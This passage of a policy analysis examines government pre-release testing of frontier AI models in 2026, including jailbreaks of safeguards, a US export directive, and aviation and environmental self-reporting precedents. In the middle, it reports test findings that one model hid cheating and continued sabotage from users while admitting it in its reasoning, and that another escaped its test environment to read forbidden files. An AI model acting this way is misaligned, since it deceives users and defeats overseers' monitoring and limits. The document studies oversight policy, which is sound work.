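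Narayan's answer is right about what the models could do but too generous about what their safeguards could stop. He also told the committee that Britain gets "a first look at the models well before deployment". That fits the early copies of Mythos 5 but not the final safeguards on Fable 5, which restricted the public's access to nearly the same abilities.

### What Anthropic changed, and why it released Fable 5

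Anthropic's system card describes no changes made in response to AISI's findings on Fable 5, only a plan to improve the safeguards over time and keep working with AISI.

Anthropic did do a lot of work on the safeguards before the launch. In Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published three weeks after the launch, the company wrote that it had doubled the number of researchers and engineers on the problem in the preceding month. It had also set the filters to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that an attacker who got slightly past them would still be some way from anything dangerous. But it doesn't attribute either decision to AISI. The one new filter that it describes adding after the launch was a response to a report by Amazon researchers. (That report also led to a US government order, after which Anthropic withdrew both models for a time.)

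Anthropic may have made changes because of AISI without reporting them. But it had little reason to hide a fix, and in 2025 it had described such fixes at length.

Anthropic's reasons for releasing the model are clearer. Its launch announcement argued that the safeguards were now robust enough for general use and that nobody could make a model completely immune to universal jailbreaks. The company aimed to make the remaining jailbreaks so slow and costly that it could catch them before anyone used them widely. To help catch them, it began keeping records of all use of its most powerful models for 30 days. It also accepted that the filters would annoy some users so that it could release the model quickly.

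It also had evidence from other testers. In a public competition, people made about 100,000 attempts to break very similar safeguards on another model, Claude Opus 4.8, and found only two narrow jailbreaks. A smaller private competition on Fable 5 itself drew about 2,000 submissions, and none produced a jailbreak. Compared with those results, AISI's progress within hours looks like a strong argument for having government experts do the testing.

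The comparison somewhat overstates AISI's advantage, because competitors had to get the model to complete a whole task and couldn't automate their attacks or go back a step after the filters blocked them. A private company, Trajectory Labs, came closer to AISI's results. In about five days it got some answers to single questions and made limited progress on longer tasks. It also adapted an earlier attack so that Opus 4.8, with Fable's safeguards, exploited a flaw in the Firefox browser. Without AISI, Anthropic would still have learned much of what AISI told it, though the British government might not have.

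Anthropic expected its filters to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts. AISI had a partial jailbreak after two days and a few hours. Whether the filters met that expectation depends on how much a partial jailbreak counts, and another week of testing might have settled the question. Anthropic alone decided it didn't need to wait, though it disclosed AISI's progress in its launch announcement.

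A week after this launch, the peer who wanted a power to stop launches told the House of Lords about the weaknesses and linked them to instructions for making dangerous substances. The system card also casts doubt on that link, because the AISI findings on safeguards that Anthropic published concern hacking. The peer may have known of other results. The published evidence shows an unfinished AISI attack on the cyber safeguards, which is a weaker basis for blocking a launch than the speech implied.

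### The record so far

The table lists the main publicly known cases up to 11 June 2026. Few have a stated testing period, so the time column mostly records what the testers managed to do.

| Developer and model | Tester | Time allowed | Depth of access | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude 3 (2024) | AISI | None before release, according to press reports | None | Release without AISI testing |
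| Google, Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | AISI | In dispute | Not public | Google DeepMind said AISI had checked it |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 (2025) | AISI and CAISI | Several rounds, before and after release | Unprotected versions, early safeguards, filter scores, internal documents | Patches and a redesign of the safeguards |
| OpenAI, ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 (2025) | AISI, on biological safeguards | From May, through both launches | Special configurations, about weekly meetings | More than a dozen reports; changes to safeguards |
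| Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | AISI | Not stated | Enough for multi-step attack simulations | AISI published its results |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5, abilities (April 2026) | AISI and CAISI | Not stated | Near-final version and one with fewer refusals | Results in the system card |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5, safeguards (April 2026) | AISI | Not stated; jailbreak took six hours | Safeguards, then a faulty copy of the final version | Several updates that AISI couldn't verify |
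| Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5, abilities (June 2026) | AISI | Not stated | Early checkpoints | Results in the system card; restricted release |
| Anthropic, Claude Fable 5, safeguards (June 2026) | AISI | "Compressed"; interim results after a few hours and about two days | Final launch version | No named change; release while tests continued |

All but one of these rows concern OpenAI or Anthropic, partly because those companies write the most about government testing. When Maynard asked whether AISI got all the models or only some, Narayan replied that it had evaluated all the recent "core frontier models" from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI. He didn't mention Meta or xAI, although both had attended the testing session at Bletchley.

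xAI agreed in May 2026 to let CAISI test its models, but neither company has announced a similar agreement with AISI. Meta's position is odder. Clegg had said in 2024 that its main relationship was with the American institute, yet Meta was not among the companies in the American agreements that NIST announced in August 2024 and May 2026.

Either company may be sharing models with AISI privately. In January 2026, Narayan refused to tell Parliament which developers other than Google DeepMind had shared their latest models before release, citing "commercial and security sensitivities" (Parallel Parliament). The questioner had treated it as known that Google DeepMind had provided Gemini 3.

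Secrecy makes sense for an unannounced model, because news of it could help a rival or move a share price. It is harder to justify for a model already on sale, which is what the question was about. Confirming that AISI had tested such a model would reveal little, except that declining to confirm another would then suggest its developer had refused access. The policy therefore protects developers from criticism when they withhold access, which lowers R, the participation condition's term for what a developer loses by refusing. A government that depends on voluntary access would do better to raise R. Narayan's answer to Maynard six months later suggests the government can say more when it wants to.

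Because of this policy, the public learns about tests mostly from developers, who decide whether to mention a test and how to describe it. OpenAI and Anthropic deserve some credit for reporting jailbreaks that embarrassed them. But if a developer gave AISI two days with a finished model and left the test out of its system card, the public couldn't tell whether AISI had been given any access at all.

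### Deep access early, thin access late

On the hopeful reading, access has grown a great deal in two years. In the spring of 2024, only one leading developer was known to be sharing models early. By 2026, AISI was testing the main models of three developers. It was receiving versions that refused fewer requests and copies of models still in training, and it had extended its tests from hacking to whether a model would sabotage research.

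Some of this would be hard to replace. If OpenAI stopped sharing models early, AISI could still test the public version of the next GPT on launch day, although refusals would hide some of its abilities. It couldn't do that with a model like Mythos 5, which Anthropic gave only to selected partners. As developers withhold more of their strongest models from public release, testers without their permission may never get to examine them.

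Britain also uses the access to prepare. In the Lords debate in June 2026, according to Westminster Brief, a minister said the government had worked with the National Cyber Security Centre, which helps British organisations defend themselves against hackers, to advise companies and regulators on the risks from Mythos in particular. The minister said that many basic precautions make such models less effective. Early access was valuable for this work even though Britain could not stop the launch.

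The two most detailed cases from 2026, GPT-5.5 and Fable 5, support the less hopeful reading that testers get the least access when a launch is near. AISI thoroughly tested both models' capabilities but couldn't finish testing the safeguards that the public would rely on.

This needn't mean developers were reluctant. A model's abilities take shape over months of training, so a tester can start early and learn most of what it needs from an unfinished copy. But developers often keep changing the safeguards until just before release, so a tester may learn little about the final version by testing last month's. OpenAI updated its safeguards because AISI had broken them, so AISI had to start again with less time left. Even a cooperative developer will have this problem unless it leaves a gap between finishing the safeguards and launching the model.

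Delaying a launch so that AISI can check the final safeguards costs money, and only the developer can decide to do it. Maynard's evidence is strongest on this point. Two developers were voluntarily cooperating with AISI in nearly every other way, and were candid about what it found, but they still launched before it could check their final safeguards.

Access was mixed after June. AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in July, but Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from it in September, as Ticong reported. Given the pattern of access up to June, AISI would lose its best evidence about what models can do if developers responded to a power to judge dangerous capabilities by holding back early copies and less restricted versions. It would lose much less of its ability to check safeguards just before a launch, because it has had so little.

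The pattern also affects which rulings a tester could make today. Before the launch, AISI probably had enough evidence to rule on whether Mythos 5 had crossed a capability threshold for hacking, but it did not have enough to rule on whether Fable 5's safeguards made that capability safe to release. A developer whose model had crossed the threshold would want the decision to depend on whether the safeguards were good enough.

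## What happened when the US government attached consequences in 2026

In June 2026 the US government decided that Fable 5's safeguards weren't good enough. It restricted access to the model three days after launch, and Anthropic took the model offline. Over the next few months the government also delayed an OpenAI launch, drew up a testing framework that it didn't publish, and asked developers to hold new models back from AISI.

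The events of summer 2026 are the closest thing so far to a test of the objection that testers would lose voluntary access if they judged dangerous capabilities. If developers share models only because sharing has no bad consequences for them, they should have started sharing less that summer. The test is messy because the government acted through several agencies at once and CAISI had little visible role.

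### A voluntary programme with a compulsory label

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. Most of it is about defending American computer systems, but one section gave a group of agencies 60 days to set up a process for examining new models' hacking ability (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026).

The agencies had to build a classified benchmark, or set of tests, and define the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence service, decides which models have reached that level. The director consults several other officials, but the order doesn't mention CAISI. In this section, the Commerce Department is only consulted, through the head of NIST.

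The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer could ask the government whether a model was covered, hand it over for up to 30 days, and help choose the organisations that would get it next. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The 30 days end when those organisations get the model, which may be before its public release. If the developer of Kestrel, our invented model, planned to give it to a few banks on 1 July and to everyone else in August, the government could have it from 1 June.

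The section ends by disclaiming any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The disclaimer applies only to that section, and a later clause leaves agencies' existing legal powers intact.

Christopher Koopman, who runs a think tank called the Abundance Institute, objected that the label itself "isn't voluntary at all", noting that the NSA applies it using tests a developer can neither see nor contest (Breaking Defense, 2026). The developer can decline only the next step, handing over the model. The label has no stated penalty, but other people can attach consequences to it, as they could to a formal statement that Kestrel had crossed a line. In effect the order made the NSA, rather than CAISI, the judge of dangerous cyber capabilities. A developer that refuses access may still get the label, since the NSA could test the model once it was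 on sale.

The objection depends more on the terms of access than on the label. The order calls for rules on confidentiality, intellectual property and "use", which belong in a framework that has not been published. Strict rules on use could stop the government from acting against a developer because of something it learned from the developer's own model, so sharing would stay fairly safe. If the rules were loose, the developer's lawyers would have good reason to worry about sharing.

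### The directive against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department acted without using the new process. On 12 June, it sent Anthropic a letter telling the company to block all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone within hours (Rozenshtein 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*).

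Rozenshtein, a law professor, thought the department was probably relying on its export rules, which treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. The Bureau of Industry and Security can impose a licence requirement immediately by writing to a company, and had already used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. The government had never before enforced export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

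Rozenshtein found the legal authority plausible but not certain. Fable 5's weights stay on Anthropic's servers when a customer uses the model, and it is unclear whether such remote use is an export. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to bring foreign remote access under export controls, which suggests that existing law did not clearly cover it.

The two sides also disagreed about the facts. David Sacks said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a way past Fable 5's guardrails that could make a cyber weapon operable. By his account, officials asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or pull the model, and used export controls only after Anthropic refused. The partner was reportedly Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power.

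Anthropic said that a tester had found a narrow jailbreak, which turned up a few minor vulnerabilities that the government already knew about. It also said that other public models, including GPT-5.5, had the same problem. Outsiders cannot easily tell who was right, because the government applied no published standard for judging the evidence. The government had lifted the directive by 1 July, and Anthropic brought both models back.

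This precedent is confusing for a developer deciding whether to share its next model. Anthropic said that the US government and AISI had both tested the models before launch and that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, according to Quartz (2026). AISI did have a partial one that it was still working on. So far as anyone has reported, those tests didn't trigger the directive, but they didn't protect Anthropic from it. The finding that led to the directive came from a business partner, so Anthropic couldn't have prevented it by turning CAISI away.

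### OpenAI's launch slips by 13 days

OpenAI had planned to release its next model family, GPT-5.6, to everyone on 26 June, two weeks after the letter to Anthropic. It had shown the government its plans and the models' capabilities in advance. At the government's request, it first released the models only to a small group of partners and told officials who they were. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced this with the words "Bad news", according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved the full release, and OpenAI released the models to everyone the next day.

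OpenAI's case fits the objection better than Anthropic's does. OpenAI volunteered information to the government and then had to wait 13 days to launch. But OpenAI didn't mention a bad test result in its announcement, so the delay may have had nothing to do with what testers found. Officials might have wanted time to protect government systems, the reason they later gave for holding models back from Britain.

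The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, believes OpenAI agreed because it had seen what happened to Anthropic. The think tank has no inside evidence of OpenAI's motives, although the timing is consistent with its view. It calls the arrangement a licensing system that is "voluntary" in name only. It mostly criticises secrecy and the danger of political favouritism, and accepts that the action against Anthropic's models may have been legitimate.

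The delay probably improved the safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes four private testing organisations that got access on 3 June and looked for jailbreaks for more than a month, so they must have still been testing after 26 June, when OpenAI had planned to launch. OpenAI writes that it dealt with everything they found before the full release. AISI had needed a similar gap to finish its work on Fable 5, but GPT-5.6 had one only because the government requested it.

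### A secret framework and a set of subpoenas

The agencies reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August, roughly on schedule, and the administration declined to make it public. Several senators wrote to ask what was in it. On 13 October, in *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) was still asking which models it covered, who was allowed to read it, and whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so the two pieces are not independent criticism. In November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

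A developer that takes part presumably knows the terms, so the secrecy needn't affect its decision much. It is a bigger problem for companies that haven't joined and for AISI, which can't look up whether an American developer is free to send it a model.

Developers have said very little about the arrangement in public. OpenAI described the restricted launch as part of its "ongoing engagement" with the government, and Altman promised to make the model generally available as fast as the company could. OpenAI wrote in the preview's system card that it would keep testing and coordinating with partners in the meantime. Anthropic wrote in September that it was coordinating with the government to widen access to Mythos 5.1. Both companies had little to gain by complaining about officials whose cooperation they needed for their next launches, so their politeness isn't good evidence that they were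 content.

The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection law, also began an investigation in the summer, and in mid-October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News reported that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, according to Axios, the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

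These demands affect what a developer writes down as well as what it shares. Suppose Kestrel misbehaves in a test and its developer writes a frank account to help AISI investigate. An agency with the power to take the developer to court could subpoena that account. The developer might still let AISI test Kestrel but send a much shorter account, or explain what happened by phone. The subpoenas didn't end OpenAI's cooperation, since AISI published tests of GPT-6.2 Astra with its safeguards disabled about six weeks after the subpoenas became public. But OpenAI may have agreed to those tests earlier, and outsiders don't know how much it wrote down for them.

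### Did developers share less?

System cards give the best public evidence. By April, both CAISI and AISI had done pre-release testing of GPT-5.5. The contents list of an earlier Anthropic system card also includes both institutes, with one entry for biological tests with CAISI. The table shows what AISI is known to have received just before and after the directive.

| Model | Release in 2026 | AISI's access |
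|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | April | Near-final version and one with fewer refusals; a faulty copy of the final safeguards |
| Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | 9 June | Early checkpoints of Mythos 5; a compressed test of Fable 5's safeguards |
| *Export directive* | *12 June* | |
| GPT-5.6 | Preview 26 June, full release 9 July | Early access, the model's full reasoning, several rounds of safeguard tests |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | Tests on simulated networks |
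| Mythos 5.1 | 1 September | None before release |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | Tests before release, with cyber filters off |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Autumn | Tests with safeguards disabled, possibly after release |

OpenAI gave AISI deeper access after the directive. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the three new models, AISI could see several things that a real attacker couldn't. It could read the model's full chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before it answers), which it couldn't do for the two earlier models it used for comparison. It could also read the reasoning of the separate model that monitors users' conversations, see the exact wording of the policy this monitor enforces, and check in real time how OpenAI's filters had labelled each message.

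In AISI's tests built around impossible tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol often in its reasoning described its own tricks as cheating, then played them down or left them out when it reported to the user. A monitor that saw only the model's actions was much less reliable than one that read its reasoning. AISI could make this comparison only because OpenAI let it read that reasoning.

AISI also tested whether the model would undermine research on AI safety. It found no confirmed sabotage when it gave the model research tasks. When it placed the model partway through sabotage already under way, the model actively continued it in about 1% of cases. In roughly three quarters of those cases, the model's reasoning mentioned the sabotage but its messages to the user did not. In a hacking test, GPT-5.6 Sol completed AISI's 32-step attack on a company in seven of ten attempts.

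In every round, AISI found universal jailbreaks that defeated the safeguards against cyber misuse, often within a few hours. Some worked on long tasks, such as developing an attack on a software flaw. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block each jailbreak, but AISI expected further testing to reveal more like them.

OpenAI published this on 9 July, less than a month after the government had restricted Anthropic's models over a jailbreak that Anthropic called narrow. A developer that feared how the government might respond to an adverse finding would have had a strong reason to leave the paragraph out. OpenAI may have felt safe because it already had approval. It was also in less trouble with the administration than Anthropic was, and the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other companies' models.

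In September, OpenAI announced in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the highest in its safety framework. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI still released the model, after taking steps to protect against misuse.

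Anthropic shared Opus 5 with AISI in July, a few weeks after the directive. Anthropic judged that model to be well behind Mythos 5 at exploiting software flaws, so sharing it was less sensitive. Anthropic clearly departed from this practice with Mythos 5.1, which it didn't give to AISI before launch. The Mythos 5.1 card reports that an outside partner, which that passage doesn't name, saw the model exploit a weakness in its test environment to read files it wasn't supposed to reach.

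Nearly all of this evidence comes from OpenAI and Anthropic. A fuller comparison would need the same details for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 and Anthropic's Fable 5.2. On this evidence, companies did not generally pull back from AISI after June. American pressure explains the one prominent refusal better than fear of a British finding does.

### What happened to CAISI

However, the US government imposed the consequences, and AISI had no part in them. If the objection is right, developers should have become more guarded with American testers, but there is much less evidence on whether they did.

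CAISI had its own section in the GPT-5.5 card, but the GPT-5.6 card doesn't mention it. The later card does describe work by AISI, the evaluation groups METR and Apollo Research, and several private firms, so OpenAI was still reporting outside tests.

The testing may have moved to the NSA, which the June order put in charge of judging cyber capabilities with a classified benchmark. OpenAI couldn't publish those results even if it wanted to. This seems more likely than OpenAI deciding to give CAISI less access, since OpenAI showed the government the models' capabilities before launch. It is also possible that CAISI tested GPT-5.6 as usual and that OpenAI or the government preferred not to mention it.

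If the work did move to the NSA, American officials may know as much as before, or more, while the public knows less. A fall in what developers publish would then look like a fall in what they share with the government. People could also overestimate how much developers share, because a developer could announce that it had given the government the full 30 days but have provided only shallow access, and hardly anyone outside a classified programme would find out.

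### Why continued sharing proves less than it seems to

The directive was not much like a ruling by a tester. Amazon reportedly supplied the finding, and the Commerce Department acted on it through export law. Anthropic therefore learned that the government could shut down a model, but not that letting CAISI test a model made a shutdown more likely. A developer could reasonably conclude that it should share more, so that friendly testers would find the next jailbreak before another company did.

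The GPT-5.6 delay is a better test in this respect, because OpenAI's own disclosure came before the request. The delay lasted 13 days, and OpenAI still gave its next major model to AISI. But 13 days is a mild penalty, and a developer that accepts a short delay might still hide a model from a body that could keep it off the market for a year.

After 12 June, refusing had also become riskier, because a developer that declined to show the government a powerful new model could reasonably fear receiving a letter too. Developers stood to lose more from a ruling but also more from refusing, so the participation condition could still hold. A tester might therefore be able to judge models and keep its access, but this depends on the government's ability to hurt the developer, and Britain has much less of that than the United States.

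Anthropic's history with the administration makes the company's behaviour even harder to interpret. The Pentagon was already fighting Anthropic in court over its designation as a supply-chain risk. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, responded to the June directive by celebrating the department's earlier decision to remove Anthropic. Other developers could have seen this as a dispute with one company, which would have given them no reason to change how they treated testers.

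The summer was also probably too short to show an effect. The private firms' access to GPT-5.6 began nine days before the directive, and OpenAI had probably arranged AISI's tests by then as well. A company that has promised testers a model, assigned engineers and set up special accounts is unlikely to cancel because of a letter sent to somebody else. If the events of June made developers more cautious, the effects would appear first in agreements they negotiated in the autumn, and later in the system cards for the models those agreements covered.

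The evidence weakens the simplest form of the objection, that developers would withdraw access as soon as consequences appeared. At least one developer didn't, and it let AISI look more closely than before. But the evidence doesn't show what developers would do if CAISI or AISI itself signed the order.

### Washington's control over British access

The directive of 12 June applied to all foreign nationals, so it presumably covered AISI's British staff. Unless AISI had a special arrangement, it lost access to Fable 5 because of American worries about safeguards it was still testing. Liam Byrne may have been referring to this in July when he complained that the United States had recently delayed Britain's access to some advanced models.

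On 24 September, two days after President Trump met Andy Burnham at the United Nations, Politico reported that the White House had asked for new models to be held back from AISI. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Stan. The US government said it wanted to secure its own systems before partners saw the models. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute didn't have access to Anthropic's latest model.

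Butcher writes that the White House gave the order in September and that this prompted Anthropic to restrict Mythos 5.1, but Anthropic launched that model on 1 September. Either the order came at the very start of the month or Anthropic was following an earlier understanding. The second explanation would fit the official's statement that this was standing policy for every new frontier model.

The Next Web reported that on 10 September Anthropic gave ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, the older Mythos 5. This is also consistent with a policy of giving allies a model only after the Americans have finished with it. British officials worried that American developers were becoming protectionist, but the developers may have had less choice than those officials supposed.

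According to Butcher, the reversal in October restored AISI's access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It permits developers to share models with AISI "without running afoul" of the administration, as The Straits Times put it. Britain learned of the reversal much as the public had learned of the ban, through officials and newspapers rather than a published rule. Two days later, Conner still listed sharing models with foreign governments among the framework's open questions. Unless the framework settles this question, the White House could withdraw the permission before the next big launch.

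Britain lost this access without having judged anything, so staying an adviser protects access less reliably than British ministers have suggested.

Judging could still put AISI's access at risk. If AISI could block an American product, the White House would have a much stronger reason to keep unreleased models away from it. Anthropic might be willing to accept a British ruling, but its own government could still stop it from taking part. The objection to judging is usually about developers' goodwill, but Britain needs permission from both the developers and the American government.

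Narayan seems to have thought he had some freedom to act. On 12 October, the day after the news of the reversal, he was due to give a speech in London warning that AI developers couldn't be left to regulate themselves. But the measures Butcher describes were mild. They would require operators of critical infrastructure to report security breaches involving AI, and would place no new duty on Anthropic or OpenAI to hand over a model.

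## What people and firms disclose when the recipient can punish them

AI developers have had only a few months to change their behaviour in response to the events of 2026, but evidence from aviation and environmental regulation covers decades. American pilots have been deciding what to tell a government that can suspend their licences for 50 years, and they reported far more once the agency that punishes them stopped receiving the reports. For about 30 years, American companies have also had to decide whether to report their own violations of environmental rules. One large study found that they reported more when the authorities had recently taken action against them.

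### Pilots didn't trust their regulator's promise

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner crashed in the mountains of northern Virginia, killing 92 people. United Airlines had a similar incident that October but shared the details only within the company, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which writes and enforces the flying rules, wanted to hear about such incidents before they became accidents. In spring 1975 it opened a reporting scheme. Under the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (1975), the agency would discipline nobody for a violation if anyone involved reported it in writing within five days. This protection didn't cover accidents, crimes, reckless flying, gross negligence or wilful misconduct. The FAA would also keep names secret on request, as far as the law allowed.

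The FAA promised not to punish pilots who admitted ordinary mistakes, but it received fewer than 1,500 reports in 11 months, and many were of little use. The FAA's *Federal Aviation Administration Activities In the Agency's 50th Year* attributes this to fear that the agency would punish people anyway.

Pilots had some grounds for this fear. From 1968 to 1971 the FAA had run a similar scheme for near collisions. *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Eisenbraun, 1980) says that the agency revoked the scheme's immunity after about a year, and that reports then fell so steeply that the agency ended the scheme. This is the most direct evidence in the aviation case, because the recipient stayed the same and only the protection changed. But Eisenbraun gives no figures and relies on testimony from aviation groups that were then fighting to keep a later immunity rule. The FAA's own history attributes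 the scheme's failure to the agency's reluctance to guarantee anonymity.

People worried about more than punishment. Eisenbraun writes that those who had supplied data for the near-collision study thought the FAA had manipulated it or left it out.

### NASA takes over the reports

The FAA then asked NASA, which has no power to discipline pilots, to receive the reports instead. The new system opened on 15 April 1976.

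A NASA lawyer or pilot read each report first. NASA sent reports of crimes to the Justice Department and reports of accidents to the accident investigators. It left the reporter's name on these reports and sent copies to the FAA. For every other report, an analyst phoned the reporter if anything was unclear, then removed the name and other identifying details. NASA mailed the strip of paper bearing the name back to the reporter, who could use it as proof of filing. The FAA could ask whether a report existed about a particular incident, and if one did, the FAA normally had to drop its case.

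*NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System Quarterly Report Number 76-1* (Billings, Lauber and colleagues, 1976) records that NASA received 1,464 reports in the system's first three months. About 99% of the reporters gave their names. NASA passed on 12 accident reports with names attached and found no crimes to refer.

The agencies' counts imply that reports rose about 3.5-fold, from fewer than 140 a month to 488. The FAA said that they had more than doubled, while Eisenbraun repeats a claim from a congressional hearing that they rose about tenfold.

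| Period | Who received reports | Who escaped penalties | Reports a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1975–76 | FAA | Everyone involved | Fewer than 140 |
| April–July 1976 | NASA | Everyone involved | 488 |
| 1976–79 | NASA | Everyone involved | More than 400 |
| 1979 to mid-1990s | NASA | Only the person who reported, with more exceptions | About 1,400 on average |
| 2023 | NASA | Only the person who reported, with more exceptions | 8,841 |

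The promise about penalties was nearly the same before and after NASA took over, so it can't explain the jump in reports in 1976. The main change was that the agency making the promise no longer held the pilot's name. But the main aviation organisations, which had mostly opposed the FAA's version, also recommended NASA's to their members, and that probably brought in some reports by itself.

### The 1979 argument over penalties

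In March 1979 Langhorne Bond, the head of the FAA, announced that he would end the waiver of penalties but keep the reports anonymous. He complained that the waiver had stopped 116 cases against airline pilots in 1976 and 1977, when the agency completed 324. He also said that at least one airline had given its pilots blank forms and told them to file one whenever they might have come close to breaking a rule.

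Congressman John Burton, whose subcommittee oversaw the FAA, answered that about 28% of the lost cases were the agency's own fault, because it hadn't checked with NASA within the 45 days allowed. The president of the pilots' union warned that no pilot would give detailed information and then let the FAA "build a case against him". He misunderstood Bond's plan, under which the FAA still wouldn't have seen the reports, but the misunderstanding matters because pilots decide whether to report based on the risk they believe they are taking.

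The two sides compromised. From July 1979 the waiver protected only the person who filed the report, and only if they could prove they had sent it within ten days. The FAA could still record a violation, but it would not fine the person or suspend their licence. The waiver did not cover deliberate violations or people the agency had already found to have broken the rules. In exchange, a new regulation barred the FAA from using the reports in enforcement, except for crimes and accidents. Much the same terms apply today, although an earlier violation now counts against a pilot for only five years, according to the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021). The FAA also says that NASA has never breached confidentiality.

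Reports kept rising after the government weakened pilots' protection from penalties, although some had feared that reporting would collapse. According to Reynard's *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*, NASA had received more than 297,000 reports by the mid-1990s. The totals overstate how little the change worried pilots, because it gave everyone involved in an incident a reason to file separately. Air traffic also grew, and people can now report online.

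Reynard, who directed the programme, thought that a system like this might succeed without waiving penalties but that a bar on using the reports was essential. The participation condition, which multiplies the loss from an adverse ruling (L) by the extra risk that sharing creates (p1 − p0), helps to explain why. If the FAA can't use a pilot's report, it can catch the pilot only through another source, such as radar or a complaint, which it could also do if the pilot hadn't reported. The extra risk is then zero, so reporting is safe however large the penalty. Waiving penalties can also leave a pilot who reports better off than one who keeps quiet.

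### Companies that confess to the agency that fines them

Companies that report their own violations to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) have no such barrier, because they report under their own names to the body that can fine them. Stafford's *Does Self-Policing Help the Environment?* explains that under the EPA's Audit Policy, introduced in 1995, a company gets a reduced civil penalty or none if it finds a violation through a documented self-audit, reports it and corrects it within 60 days.

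Disclosure doesn't always fall when the recipient can punish. Short and Toffel (2008), in *Coerced Confessions*, compared facilities that disclosed violations under this policy with others that didn't, using comprehensive data on the policy's use. Facilities were more likely to disclose if they had recently faced one of several enforcement measures. They were also more likely to disclose if they had immunity from prosecution for what they disclosed.

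This is a correlation in records, not an experiment. Regulators may target enforcement at facilities with more problems, which also have more to disclose. The result still counts against any general rule that people and firms disclose less to recipients who threaten to punish them.

By contrast, *Corporate self policing and the environment*, published in *Criminology* in 2006, found no evidence that inspections and enforcement increased disclosure. It compared all 551 companies that disclosed a violation under the policy between October 1998 and September 2000 with a random sample of 551 that hadn't used the policy but had been caught breaking environmental law in the same period.

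The two findings may conflict less than they seem to. The 2006 control group consisted of companies that had been caught, and frequently inspected companies are more likely to be caught. The group may therefore have faced an unusually large amount of enforcement, which would hide any tendency for enforcement to encourage confessions. Short and Toffel also studied individual facilities, whereas the 2006 study counted whole companies, and a visit to one plant may not worry the managers of another. Even so, one study on each side is too little evidence to conclude that threats reliably make companies more open.

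The 2006 study also found that companies were more likely to use the policy to disclose failures to report required information than more serious violations, which involved emissions or permits. A regulator that counted disclosures could have been satisfied with the total while learning little about the worst pollution.

Companies may also gain more than a smaller fine by disclosing violations. Toffel and Short (2011), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, found that regulators treated disclosure as a sign that a company was policing itself well and moved enforcement effort elsewhere. This rewards honesty, though a cynical company could try to get the same benefit by disclosing something trivial.

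### When a threat makes honesty pay

The participation condition needs a small change to cover the EPA's bargain, because it has used a single L for everyone. Under a leniency policy, a company that confesses faces a smaller loss than one that gets caught. Leaving other costs and benefits aside, confessing pays when

p1 × (loss after confessing) < p0 × (loss after being caught)

In an invented example, a factory with a leaking pipe faces a fine of $100,000, or $10,000 if it confesses. A confession is certain to bring the smaller fine, so p1 is 1. If inspectors have a one-in-five chance of finding a hidden leak, hiding it costs $20,000 on average, and the factory should confess. If the chance is one in twenty, the average cost falls to $5,000, and the factory should keep quiet.

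If both fines double, the factory that expects inspectors saves $20,000 by confessing, up from $10,000, and the factory that doesn't expect them saves $10,000 by hiding the leak, up from $5,000. Heavier penalties therefore strengthen whichever incentive a factory already had. Confessing cuts the fine to a tenth in this example, so it is the better choice only when the chance of getting caught is above one in ten. Without the discount, a factory with any chance of escaping would do better to hide the leak, and a higher fine would strengthen its incentive to hide.

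| What differs | Term in the condition | Effect on disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| The regulator would probably find the fault anyway | Higher p0 | Raises it |
| The recipient can't use the report or pass it on | p1 falls to about p0 | Raises it |
| Confessing earns leniency | Lower L, but only for those who confess | Raises it |
| The discloser could lose a livelihood | Higher L | Lowers it, unless one of the conditions above offsets it |

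A person differs most from a firm in the last row. A pilot whose licence the FAA suspends can't work as a pilot, and nothing else replaces that income. A large company can pay a fine and keep operating, and it has lawyers to work out whether confessing is worthwhile. It also has employees who know about the leak and might report it, which raises p0. The 2006 study found that large companies used the Audit Policy more than small ones did, which fits this explanation.

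The FAA seems to draw the same distinction. It asks pilots to report to NASA, but its *Aircraft Certification Service Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program* (2016) invites aircraft manufacturers and design approval holders to disclose their apparent breaches to the FAA itself.

### Free advice, with a duty to fix what it finds

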